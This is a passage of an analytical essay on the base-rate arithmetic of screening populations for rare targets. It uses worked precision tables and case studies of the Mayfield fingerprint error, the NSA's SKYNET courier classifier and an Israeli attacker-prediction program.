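In the second row, 80% of members who have one feature also have the next, compared with 40% of innocent people. In the third row, everyone who has one feature has all three, as a cousin of a known case might. The second and third features therefore add no information, and the probability stays at the 2% that the first gives alone. A program that multiplied the three ratios anyway would assign a probability of 89% to each of the 10,190 people in that row, implying that about 9,000 of them are members.

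Liu's payment system is designed to count overlapping evidence more than once. If two accounts share a device fingerprint, a browser cookie and an internet address, the link between them gets a weight of three, although a single laptop could produce all three matches. Liu reports that adding up the links gave 3–5% higher precision than averaging them or taking the strongest one. Adding them up may well be the right way to decide which accounts a fraud analyst should look at first, but the higher precision doesn't show whether a probability based on the total would be correct.

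A classifier that uses the features jointly can learn how much they overlap, given enough examples. The pool contains plenty of innocent people with all three contact features, but examples of members are scarcer. If the three features overlapped completely, a random list of 200 known cases would include about 40 people with all three. With ten features that overlap in different ways, many combinations would appear on the list only once or twice, or not at all, and the classifier's estimates for those combinations would be guesses.

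## Rare targets and the number of innocent people flagged

Suppose the service in the invented territory solves all these problems and builds a classifier that flags 90% of members and only 1% of innocent people. When the classifier scores all 1,000,000 adults, it flags 900 of the 1,000 members and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent people. Only 8% of the 10,890 people flagged are members.

The share of true members is even lower among newly flagged people. If the classifier flags known and hidden members at the same rate, 180 of the 900 members it flags are already on the service's list. The other 720 make up 6.7% of the flagged people who were not on the list. For simplicity, the figures below include the known cases.

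### From error rates to precision

The same calculation works for any population. If α is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then members whom the system flags make up a share α·R of the population, and innocent people whom it flags make up (1 − α)·F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = α·R / (α·R + (1 − α)·F)

With recall fixed at 90%, the territory gives these results:

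| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

Finding more of the members hardly helps. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system that caught every member would have a precision of 9% instead of 8%. Prevalence matters far more, as the precision of the same classifiers in other populations shows:

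| Prevalence | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

When the false positive rate equals the prevalence, about half the flags are wrong. If the group is ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be ten times lower to keep the same precision.

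The precision formula is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A flag is 90 times more common among members (90%) than among innocent people (1%), so its likelihood ratio is 90. Before the flag, the odds that an adult in the territory is a member are 1 to 999. Afterwards they are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is the same 8%.

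To be 95% certain that someone is a member, the service needs odds of 19 to 1. The starting odds are 1 to 999, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or about 19,000. At that ratio, a classifier with 90% recall could flag at most 47 of the 999,000 innocent people.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

A claim that a system is 90% accurate can mean at least three things, with very different results for the people it scores:

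| Meaning of "90% accurate" | Innocent people flagged | Members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The system classifies 90% of all people correctly | 99,000 to 100,000 | 0 to 1,000 |
| It flags 10% of innocent people | 99,900 | 900, if recall is 90% |
| 10% of the people it flags are innocent | 100 | 900, if recall is 90% |

The first meaning is the least informative, because a system that misclassifies 100,000 people could have found every member or none of them. The second and third sound alike, but they differ by a factor of a thousand in the number of innocent people flagged. The 10% error rate the press reported for Lavender appears to be the third kind.

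### Lists that always come back full

Many systems have no fixed threshold for flagging someone and return the *k* highest-scoring names, where the user chooses *k*. Suppose the service has a perfect ranking, which puts all 800 hidden members above every innocent person, and investigates the top 1,000 names each year. The first year's list contains 800 members and 200 innocent people. The second year's list contains 1,000 innocent people, because the first included every member. Those people still resemble the known cases more than anyone else the service has yet to investigate.

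The FBI made a mistake of this kind in 2004, after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, and a computer searched for it in databases covering more than 47 million people. The search returned up to 20 candidates from each database, according to the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*. An examiner wrongly decided that the print came from the fourth candidate on one list, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI held him for 14 days before it accepted that the print belonged to an Algerian man whom the Spanish police had identified.

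The Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* explains that such a search is designed to find the true source, if the database contains it, along with the closest non-matches. A bigger database makes those non-matches closer. If one innocent person in a million had a print similar enough to fool an examiner, the databases would contain about 47 such people. If the police had instead found a single innocent suspect by other means, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that his print was as similar.

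A fingerprint expert told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one came from computer searches. This suggests that the searches carry a danger, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many correct identifications they produced.

### When a second check helps

A second check can remove most of the innocent people, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the service runs everyone it has flagged through a second classifier, which also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% in the population as a whole. If the two classifiers err independently, the odds of membership for someone whom both flag are 1/999 × 90 × 90, or about 8 to 1. The result is much worse if their errors overlap:

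| Share of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people whom the second check also flags | Innocent people left | Members left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 810 | 89% |
| 30% | 2,997 | 810 | 21% |
| 100% (the second check repeats the first) | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |

The second classifier's false positive rate in the whole population is 1% in every row. The number of innocent people flagged by both classifiers depends on the second's error rate among the innocent people the first has already flagged.

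In the Mayfield case, three more examiners agreed with the first. Two worked for the FBI, and a panel of outside experts judged that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" their work. Mayfield's own lawyers had chosen the third. All of them were also looking at the same unusual resemblance, since as many as ten ridge details on Mayfield's finger corresponded to details on the Algerian's.

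The FBI has since introduced blind verification for the riskiest cases, according to the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. This removes one reason for repeating an error, but both examiners can still be misled by the same resemblance. Similarly, an analyst who checks a flagged man by rereading the phone records that produced his score is unlikely to discover that the man's cousin was using the phone.

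The number of people wrongly flagged by repeated screening also depends on how often the errors fall on the same people. In 2003, a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned Congress that screening all Americans every month with an error rate of 0.1% could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, object that this estimate treats each month's errors as largely independent. If the system flagged the same people every month, the total would stay at about 300,000, but then waiting for a second or third flag before acting would not clear any of them.

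### The objection to data mining for terrorists

The committee was writing about Total Information Awareness, a research program the Pentagon began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critics feared it would lead to searches of everyone's purchases, travel and messages for signs of terrorism. As InformationWeek reported in *Data Debate*, one of the program's managers said early tests had produced "a large number of false positives." Congress cut off the program's funding in 2003, but the argument about such searches continued for years.

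In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a well-known version of the objection. He supposed that Americans generate a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, and that ten of these are terrorist plots. With a false positive rate of 1%, a system would raise a billion false alarms for every real plot, which amounts to 27 million false alarms a day. Even a rate of one in a million would produce about 2,750 a day. Schneier contrasted this with credit-card fraud, which affects about 1% of cards a year and follows recognizable patterns, and where a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

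Readers of the essay objected that it compared cards with events, instead of payments with events or cards with people. They had a point, because investigators follow up people, and one person can set off many alarms. But the problem remains serious when the unit is a person. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that catches 99% of cases but is wrong about 1% of healthy people. Among 300 million Americans, the test would correctly identify 297,000 people with the disease and send nearly 3 million healthy people for a needless biopsy.

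Jonas and Harper also argue that terrorism provides too few examples to learn from. Card companies have thousands of known frauds a year, while major terrorist attacks are years apart and each is different. Their main evidence is a search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. He looked for people in America with characteristics that he thought suggested ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the 19 September 11 hijackers.

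Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate of more than 99%, but that is the share of people on the list who were not hijackers. The false positive rate, the share of innocent Americans who were put on the list, was about 0.0004%. People on the list were roughly 65,000 times as likely to be hijackers as the average American. Asher made the list after the attack, when investigators already knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have made a similar list beforehand.

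The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) similarly called the fully automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal." It reasoned that, without a well-defined idea of what a threat looks like, unusual behavior is far more often harmless than dangerous. It was more open to searching for patterns that analysts had reason to connect with terrorism, as long as the results served only as leads. PU learning is closer to this second kind of search because it starts from known cases, but the arithmetic of rare groups applies to both.

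### Narrowing the pool first

Defenders of data mining replied that nobody would design a system to screen the whole population once and treat everyone it flagged as a terrorist. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Kim Taipale (2007) told a Senate committee that screening 300 million people once for 3,000 terrorists, with an error rate of 0.1%, would flag about 100 innocent people for each terrorist. He proposed starting with a group in which terrorists are more common, screening it in stages, and collecting more data only on those who remain.

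Limiting the search to a place where members are concentrated can work very well. Suppose an informer reveals that half of the territory's 1,000 members live in a district of 20,000 adults, a prevalence of 2.5%. If the original classifier performs as well in the district as elsewhere, it flags 450 members and 195 innocent people, for a precision of 70%. The drawback is that the service doesn't look for the 500 members who live outside the district.

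However, narrowing the pool is itself a first check, so it helps only if the classifier adds new information. If detection is even, 900 of the 10,000 people who often change phones are members. A classifier that flags everyone who often changes phones has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.91%. If a service searched only among these 10,000 people, the same classifier would flag all of them again, so the false positive rate within that pool would be 100% and precision would stay at 9%.

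Jensen and colleagues simulated a system that uses links between people to narrow the pool. It scores everyone, gathers links starting from the top 2%, and then averages each person's score with their contacts' scores. The averaging improved the ranking, and the system needed complete records for only about 10% of people.

In the best case of their model, terrorists work in cells of five, everyone else belongs to an equally close group of five, and all links stay within the groups. With scores of the quality that Jensen and colleagues used in their main example, catching 90% of members with a single score means flagging 41% of innocent people. Averaging five scores reduces this to 1.9%. In the territory, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from about 413,000 to 19,000, which is still more than twenty times the 900 members.

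Real data would be less favorable. Jensen and colleagues recognize that the method barely helps with people who act alone, and that members of the same group, such as brothers who share a phone, are likely to share errors as well as links.

Jonas and Harper make an exception for data already known to contain a high proportion of terrorists, and they favor following links from known suspects. They therefore disagree with Taipale more about whether statistical patterns can narrow the search well enough than about whether narrowing it is valuable.

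### Using scores only to order investigations

A precision of 8% may be good enough for deciding whom to investigate first. If the service investigates 1,000 people picked at random from the whole territory, it will find one member on average, compared with about 83 if it picks them at random from the 10,890 people flagged. Taipale calls this improvement over random choice "lift" and argues that any appreciable lift helps allocate scarce investigators. He would use the results only as leads, never as proof of guilt, and the National Research Council likewise opposes any arrest or search based solely on data mining.

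The objection depends on what an investigation does to the other 917 people. Taipale cites a 1971 case in which a US court accepted profiling of possible hijackers as a reason to search airline passengers, although only 6% of those selected were armed. In Europe, police analyse airline bookings automatically, and the law requires a person to review each match, as the European Law Blog notes in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. The campaign group EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that five out of six people the automated analysis flagged were wrongly identified. A precision of one in six may justify a second look at a booking, but it would be a poor basis for any action the review could not undo.

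Ordinary investigations also begin with more suspects than culprits. Wainer and Savage report that about 90% of cases brought under the Justice Department's international terrorism program ended without further action. Some of those cases may have involved guilty people who weren't prosecuted because the evidence was too weak, so the figure is not an error rate. Automated screening differs in scale, because a service can flag 10,000 people in an afternoon without having the staff to clear them.

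### Members are more common than attackers

Much of the objection's force comes from the rarity of attacks. In *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier quotes an essay that supposes one person in a million is a terrorist about to commit a crime. Membership of a violent group, or willingness to join one, is more common. Jensen and colleagues put potential terrorists at less than one in 10,000 people in the United States, even on extremely high estimates. An armed group that controls territory can be a much larger share of the population there. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the number of innocent people flagged for each correct flag changes enormously:

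| Prevalence of the people sought | Innocent people flagged for each correct flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.5 |

So Schneier's argument against searching for plots does not automatically rule out searching for members. A larger group also provides more known cases to learn from. Taipale makes a similar reply to the claim that terrorism has no patterns, by proposing that systems look for more common activities that can precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases.

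These searches are easier because their targets include people who are not planning an attack. Most people who steal an identity or send money abroad are not planning one, and neither are many members of an armed group. Suppose one member in a hundred will ever take part in an attack, and nobody outside the group will. A person with a 47% chance of membership then has about a 0.5% chance of taking part in one.

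## Testing a classifier when no one is known to be innocent

The calculations so far used given values for a classifier's recall and false positive rate. A service that has only a known list and an unlabeled pool must estimate both without data on anyone confirmed to be innocent.

Recall is easier to estimate. The service hides some known cases during training, so that the program can't memorize them, then scores them and calculates the share the program flags. Bekker and Davis note that, under SCAR, this share estimates the recall among all members.

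The false positive rate is harder, because the service has no confirmed innocents to score. It can count how many people the classifier flags in the whole population, but that total mixes correct flags with wrong ones:

flagged share = α·recall + (1 − α)·false positive rate

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, rearrange this equation to get the false positive rate:

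false positive rate = (flagged share − α·recall) / (1 − α)

Precision is α·recall divided by the flagged share, so both figures depend on the prevalence α. Suppose the classifier in the invented territory flags 180 of the 200 known cases, each hidden in turn, and 10,890 of the million adults. Those counts are compatible with groups of very different sizes:

| True members | Members flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
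|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 1.07% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.00% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.64% | 41% |
| 12,100 | 10,890 | 0% | 100% |

When the group is rare, the false positive rate is easy to estimate. Even if the service counted every flag as a mistake, it would estimate the rate at 1.09%, close to the true 1% for a group of 1,000. Precision is much less certain because it rises in proportion to the number of members. A service can truthfully report a false positive rate of at most 1.1% without knowing whether 2% or 41% of its flags are right.

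### When the list misleads the test

A biased list can make the recall estimate badly wrong. A classifier that flags everyone in the territory who often changes phones will flag 180 of the 200 known cases, an apparent recall of 90%. That estimate is correct in the even-detection case. In the uneven case, only 200 of the 1,000 members often change phones, so the true recall is 20%. The other 800 hardly affect the estimate because the service has caught few of them.

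Wrong names on the list distort the estimate too. If 40 of the 200 names belong to random innocents, a classifier that flags 90% of members and 1% of innocent people will flag only about 72% of the list. Jain and colleagues correct for this with the list purity β:

recall = [(1 − α)·(share of list flagged) − (1 − β)·(share of population flagged)] / (β − α)

With the correct prevalence and purity, the formula gives 90% again, but it assumes that the mistakes are random. If the 40 innocents were all civil-defence workers, and the classifier also flagged 90% of people in that occupation, the formula would give a recall of 112%. Jain and colleagues take impossible results like this as a sign that the assumptions may not hold.

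They also correct the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member above a random non-member. Someone who tests with the pool in place of non-members will sometimes compare a known member with a hidden one, and such a comparison is a coin toss. For a pure list, the correction is

AUC = (AUC measured against the pool − α/2) / (1 − α)

At a prevalence of 0.1% this changes almost nothing, so a service with a fair list can test its ranking reasonably well without knowing how large the group is.

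Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 public datasets. The corrected figures were very accurate with the true prevalence and purity and often good with estimated values, but a poor estimate of prevalence makes the correction inaccurate. On bank records with a pure list, the uncorrected AUC was too low by 4 percentage points on average, while the figures corrected with estimates were off by 9 to 12 points, depending on the method.

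In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), Claesen, De Smet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different approach. They show that estimating any measure based on counts of right and wrong flags reduces to estimating the share of hidden members in the pool. They too assume that the known cases are a random sample.

### Choosing between classifiers

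An evaluator can tell which of two classifiers is better without knowing the prevalence. Bekker and Davis describe a popular score for this, recall squared divided by the share of people flagged. Under SCAR, it equals precision times recall, divided by the prevalence. Since the prevalence is the same for both classifiers, the score ranks them by precision times recall.

For example, the classifier with 90% recall that flags 1.089% of the territory's population scores 74. A stricter one that finds half of the members and flags 0.1% of the population scores 250. The stricter one has the better combination of precision and recall, but its precision would be 10% if the group has 200 members and 50% if it has 1,000.

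Researchers often avoid the problem by using information that a real user would lack. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 articles that proposed PU classifiers and noted how little had been written about evaluating them. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many methods rely on confirmed negatives to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. Published results for such methods may therefore be better than a user with only a list of known positives and an unlabeled pool could achieve.

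They recommend two measures that need no negatives. The first is a substitute for accuracy and requires knowing the prevalence. The second is the AUC measured against the pool, which can be calculated without it. Accuracy is uninformative for a group as rare as one in a thousand, so only the AUC is much use there.

Wang and colleagues also found that many comparisons are unfair to methods that assume the pool is representative of the whole population. Researchers often create test data by removing the known cases from the pool, which lowers its share of members. If half the population are members and half of those are known, the share falls from 50% to 33%. In the territory, the share hardly changes. Once the benchmark corrected for this difference, no method did best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods did well.

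### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced these problems when it tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders among phone users in Pakistan. Its analysts described the experiment in a secret presentation, *SKYNET* (2012), which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

The analysts scored about 55 million "selectors" (here, phone identifiers), which were all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts had 80 features for each selector, on subjects such as travel and incoming calls. They did not follow calls outward from the known couriers, so a phone could score highly because it was used like a courier's phone, even if it had never called one.

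For known cases they had seven pairs of phone number and SIM card. The test worked like this:

1. Leave out one of the seven pairs and train the program on the other six.
2. Score the pair left out, and repeat for each of the seven.
3. Score random Pakistani selectors, 100,000 of them in the main test, on the assumption that none belongs to a target.
4. Set the threshold at which the program misses half of the couriers, and count the share of random selectors above it.

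The first program measured each phone's distance from the known couriers' average. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The analysts then enlarged the training list by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the mobile numbers, and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Program | Random selectors flagged when half the couriers are missed | Surveillance targets in the top 100 | Surveillance targets in the top 500 |
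|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Distance from the average, outgoing features only | 43% | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest with the extra phones | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

Distance from the average was nearly useless. It would have flagged 20% of the phones, or 11 million. The random forest was far better, and adding the extra phones cut the share it flagged by a factor of more than 20.

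However, the extra phones may have made the list less pure. A report about a courier can also mention his brother, his landlord or a man the analysts had investigated and cleared. Keeping only the phones with interesting travel patterns would remove some of these people, but it would also make the phones on the list more alike than those of real couriers.

### What 0.008% means

The NSA called 0.008% a false alarm rate, but it is the flagged share of a random sample whose true status nobody checked. Applied to 55 million phones, it means about 4,400 flags, some of which may be correct. How many are correct depends on the number of couriers:

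| Couriers among the 55 million phones | Couriers expected among the 100,000 random phones | Couriers flagged at 50% recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 11% |
| 8,800 | 16 | 4,400 | 100% |

In the test itself, 0.008% of 100,000 phones is just eight. If there were 8,800 couriers, all eight could belong to couriers, and if there were 100, probably none would, but the test result would look the same. The first row is more plausible, since leaders in hiding presumably don't have thousands of messengers, but that judgment doesn't come from the data.

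Eight flagged phones are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Eight flags would be unsurprising at any true rate between about 0.0035% and 0.016%, which would mean 1,900 to 8,700 flags in the full population.

In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) calculated 15,000 false positives by applying the 0.008% rate to the whole population of Pakistan. The NSA had scored 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better figure. For the earlier version of the random forest, they correctly applied the 0.18% rate to the 55 million phones, which gives 99,000.

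### A miss rate measured on seven phones

The 50% miss rate is even less certain. Half of seven is three and a half, so the program must have missed either three or four of the couriers. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for several results, the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with what the test found:

| Known cases tested | Cases missed | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
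|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10% to 82% |
| 7 | 4 | 18% to 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% |
| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% |

At the NSA's threshold, the random forest might find as few as one in ten couriers or as many as nine in ten. If there were 1,000 couriers and exactly 4,400 flagged phones, its precision could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

These intervals assume that the seven pairs are independent, and they may not be. One slide shows phones grouped by their 80 features, and those linked to al-Qaeda's leadership "mostly stay together". If two of the seven belonged to the same man, or to two men who traveled together, leaving one out would still leave a near-duplicate in the training data. The program would then easily find the one left out, which would reveal little about the program's chance of finding a courier the NSA had never heard of.

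A second measure in the slides shows how little can be concluded from seven cases. The *mean reciprocal rank* is the average of 1 divided by each left-out courier's rank, so a courier in second place contributes 1/2. Adding the extra phones lowered it from 1/9.9 to 1/14, a worse result, although the flagged share improved greatly. One courier slipping from second place to third would account for most of the drop. The closing slide gives the better figure on each measure, 0.008% and about 1/10, but the two figures come from different versions of the program.

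### Overlap with existing targets

The analysts also reported that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that they were surveillance targets, as were 6 of the top 100. Random guessing would have put 0.13 targets in the top 100 on average, so the program found 46 times as many. The analysts concluded in their slides that they were "on the right track".

The overlap shows that the ranking is far from random. But a surveillance target is someone the NSA suspects, and The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". Finding such targets again shows that the program's ranking agrees with the NSA's earlier suspicions, but not that either correctly identifies couriers.

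This kind of agreement can arise even when every suspicion is wrong. Suppose the service in the invented territory has long watched 1,000 people because they often travel to a border town, but all of them are traders and none is a member. If the training list comes from its analysts' reports, the program will learn to give frequent travelers high scores. Far more of the traders will then rank near the top than would by chance.

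SKYNET was vulnerable to the same problem. The number of existing targets in the top 500 rose from 5 to 21 only after the analysts added phones from NSA reports to the training data. People in those reports are more likely to be under surveillance already, and it is unclear from the slides whether the analysts removed the added phones before counting the overlap. The analysts also reported finding many new phones with "interesting travel patterns", but they had selected the extra training examples for having such patterns.

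The overlap would be better evidence if the NSA had chosen its targets for reasons unrelated to the data the program used. It may have targeted some phones because of whom they called, which the program didn't use. Even so, 479 of the top 500 phones were not existing targets, and the overlap doesn't show how many of those belonged to couriers. Investigating a random sample of those 479 would have been a more direct test.

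The presentation's most prominent success was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Grothoff and Porup call him the program's highest-rated target, but the claim on the slide is only that his phone probably scored highest among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

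Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him for broadcast. A reporter doing that work may well travel and use his phone like a courier. The program could therefore have classified his behavior correctly even though the slide mislabeled his allegiance.

His case is also circular. The slide gives his terrorism watch list number, which suggests, as The Intercept points out, that the government already had a file on him. The file and the high score then each seemed to confirm the other. In *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), emptywheel argues that the NSA had little chance of discovering such errors through drone strikes, because the United States often did not learn who it had killed.

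### Patrick Ball's criticism

Grothoff and Porup asked Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to assess the slides. Ball said that if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training, the results were "ridiculously optimistic" and the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit".

The slides do not support this for the couriers. They describe leaving out each of the seven pairs in turn, training on the other six, and then trying to find the omitted pair. Grothoff and Porup themselves write that the NSA trained the program on six and had it look for the seventh.

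The objection may still apply to the random phones. The forest needed examples of ordinary Pakistanis to learn from, and the slides mention 100,000 random selectors both in the description of training and as the test set. If the analysts used the same phones for both without further precautions, the forest would have learned to give those phones low scores, and the 0.008% would be too low. The slides are too brief to show whether this happened.

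Grothoff and Porup also object that randomly sampling 100,000 people breaks up most of the social ties among them, while the seven couriers came from a known cluster and kept theirs. This would matter if the program measured ties within the sample, but the NSA probably computed each phone's features from its full call records, which sampling would not affect. The cluster is still a concern, because the left-out phone is easier to find when it resembles the others.

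Ball made a more moderate case to SC Magazine, saying that random forests were a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. That criticism fits the slides well. He also told Grothoff and Porup that the program would overlook terrorists who differ from the ones it learned from. The seven-phone test could not have detected this problem, because the NSA had already found everyone in it.

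### From scores to strikes

The headline of Grothoff and Porup's article suggests that SKYNET may have led to thousands of deaths, but they concede that no outsider knows what happened to the people it flagged. The NSA did not respond to their questions. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the agency may since have refined or abandoned the method. The slides present the results as preliminary.

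There are reasons to doubt that a high score alone led to a strike. The program looked for couriers, who may be more useful alive. The Intercept notes that the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. A second NSA presentation published by The Intercept lists the courier models as one of several tools, alongside simple rules such as looking for frequent SIM swaps. According to *SKYNET* (2015), a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, the process also included a stage called "analytic triage". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such scores were one source of intelligence among several.

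Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a government kill list. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim the following year in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The court accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but called the step from there to a kill list "mere speculation". He had not alleged that a strike had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The government never had to disclose how it used the scores, so the ruling establishes only that Zaidan lacked evidence of a link between the two lists.

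## Thresholds, human review and what became of those flagged

Almost nothing is known about what happened to the people SKYNET ranked highest. There is more evidence about two Israeli systems. One led to prosecutions, which produced court files. Officers who used the other have described how the army chose whom to bomb, though the army denies much of their account.

### A score for future attackers

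In October 2015, young Palestinians began a wave of stabbings, shootings and car attacks on Israeli soldiers and civilians. The attackers had no organization behind them, so the Israeli Security Agency (ISA), Israel's domestic intelligence service, had no network to infiltrate. By mid-January 2016, the ISA was using a program it had built with military intelligence to identify attackers before they struck.

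The fullest account of this program is Ramati's doctoral thesis, *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025), which draws on indictments, official reports and interviews with retired agents. Ramati used to be a defence lawyer in Israel's military courts. In February 2016 he represented a 19-year-old whose interrogators had asked whether he was planning an attack, which he denied. The indictment charged the teenager only with incitement, for five Facebook posts praising dead attackers. He had forty Facebook friends. The judge called it "an artificial intelligence case" and refused bail. Ramati's legal work gave him unusual knowledge of such files, but it also meant he had long opposed the ISA in court.

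A retired agent whom Ramati calls DB described how the ISA set up the program:

1. The ISA limited the search to men aged 16 to 25 who used social media, belonged to no organization and lived in areas of intense conflict. That left about 200,000 people.
2. It gave the program its data on the individual attackers of 2015, including those who had failed. There were more than 100 profiles, covering posts, movements and other patterns.
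3. It added some negative examples.
4. The program scored the people in the pool, and agents reviewed those with high scores.

The negative examples make this slightly different from PU learning. DB called them profiles of "non-individual attackers", which could mean people who had attacked nobody or people who had attacked on behalf of an organization. Examples of the second kind would help the program tell two types of attacker apart, but would not help it recognize innocent people.

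Narrowing the pool also excluded some of the actual attackers. About 7% of them were over 25 and 5% were women, so the program could not have found these people however well it scored everyone else.

Ramati considers these conditions unusually favorable, because the ISA had a small pool and many known cases. But attackers were still rare. The ISA counted 159 attacks by individuals in 2015. If 200 of the 200,000 men would otherwise have carried out an attack within a year, the prevalence was 0.1%, the same as in the invented territory, where even a classifier with a 1% false positive rate was right about only 8% of the people it flagged.

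The ISA's own evidence shows how hard it is to do better. The agency told a military appeals court that it had studied 156 individual attackers, and 73 of them, or 47%, had made extreme statements on Facebook. The judge pointed out that more than half of the attackers had made no such statements. The court also needed to know how many peaceful people had made them. Sason Elia, who ran the ISA's information technology division, said that half a million people had posted that they wanted to kill Jews. If 47% of the 200 future attackers wrote such posts, but only 10% of the other men in the pool did, flagging everyone with an extreme post would pick out 94 attackers and 19,980 other men, so about one flag in 200 would be right.

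According to DB, the program at first produced dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant. The alerts later became more relevant, but their number hardly changed. DB said the program gave the agents about twenty names whether the situation was tense or calm. Because the length of the list was roughly fixed, it did not indicate how many attackers there were.

Another retired agent, BC, said that the agents' judgments of each alert went back into the program to improve it. This would have trained the program to identify people the agents considered worth their attention. It would have improved the program's ability to find attackers only if the agents could recognize attackers.

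### What happened to the people it flagged

The agents reserved immediate arrest for cases that looked urgent, such as a man who fitted the profile and had just posted a picture of himself with a weapon or suddenly shaved off his beard. Most often they phoned a flagged man to tell him the ISA was watching him. They sometimes warned his family, or asked the Palestinian Authority to pick him up and talk to him for a few days. DB estimated that about 5% of some 2,000 alerts led to charges.

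Prosecutors could not legally charge a man with an attack that a program had predicted, so they charged him with incitement. Ramati went to court to make the army release its indictments, and received 254. He removed those that predated the program and those in which someone else had already testified against the defendant. He then sorted the remaining 154 by the defendant's popularity on Facebook, the reactions to his posts, and the posts' content and timing. He attributed 104 to the program and 41 to soldiers who were searching for influential inciters, and left 9 unclassified. No official source has confirmed this division, although 104 is close to 5% of 2,000.

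None of the 104 indictments contained corroborating evidence of a planned attack, such as a weapon, farewell letter, witness or confession. The lack of confessions is striking because Ramati and a colleague had earlier found that suspects confessed in about 97% of ISA investigations and 63% of police investigations. The ISA had also supposedly arrested only the people it saw no other way to stop, so this group should have contained more real attackers than the rest of those flagged.

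Ramati's preferred explanation is that the program was bad at finding attackers, but he considers several others:

- It may be hard to get someone to confess to planning an attack.
- Investigators may have thought that the Facebook posts were enough.
- People who confessed may have gone into administrative detention, which is imprisonment without trial on secret evidence. Ramati could not see those files.
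- The program may have recognized attackers before they had thought of attacking.

The third explanation is possible but weak, because a confession would have made an ordinary prosecution easy. Elia encouraged the fourth by saying he could tell what was in a person's subconscious from 70 Facebook likes. No evidence from an investigation could refute this fourth explanation, because it predicts that investigators will find no plan.

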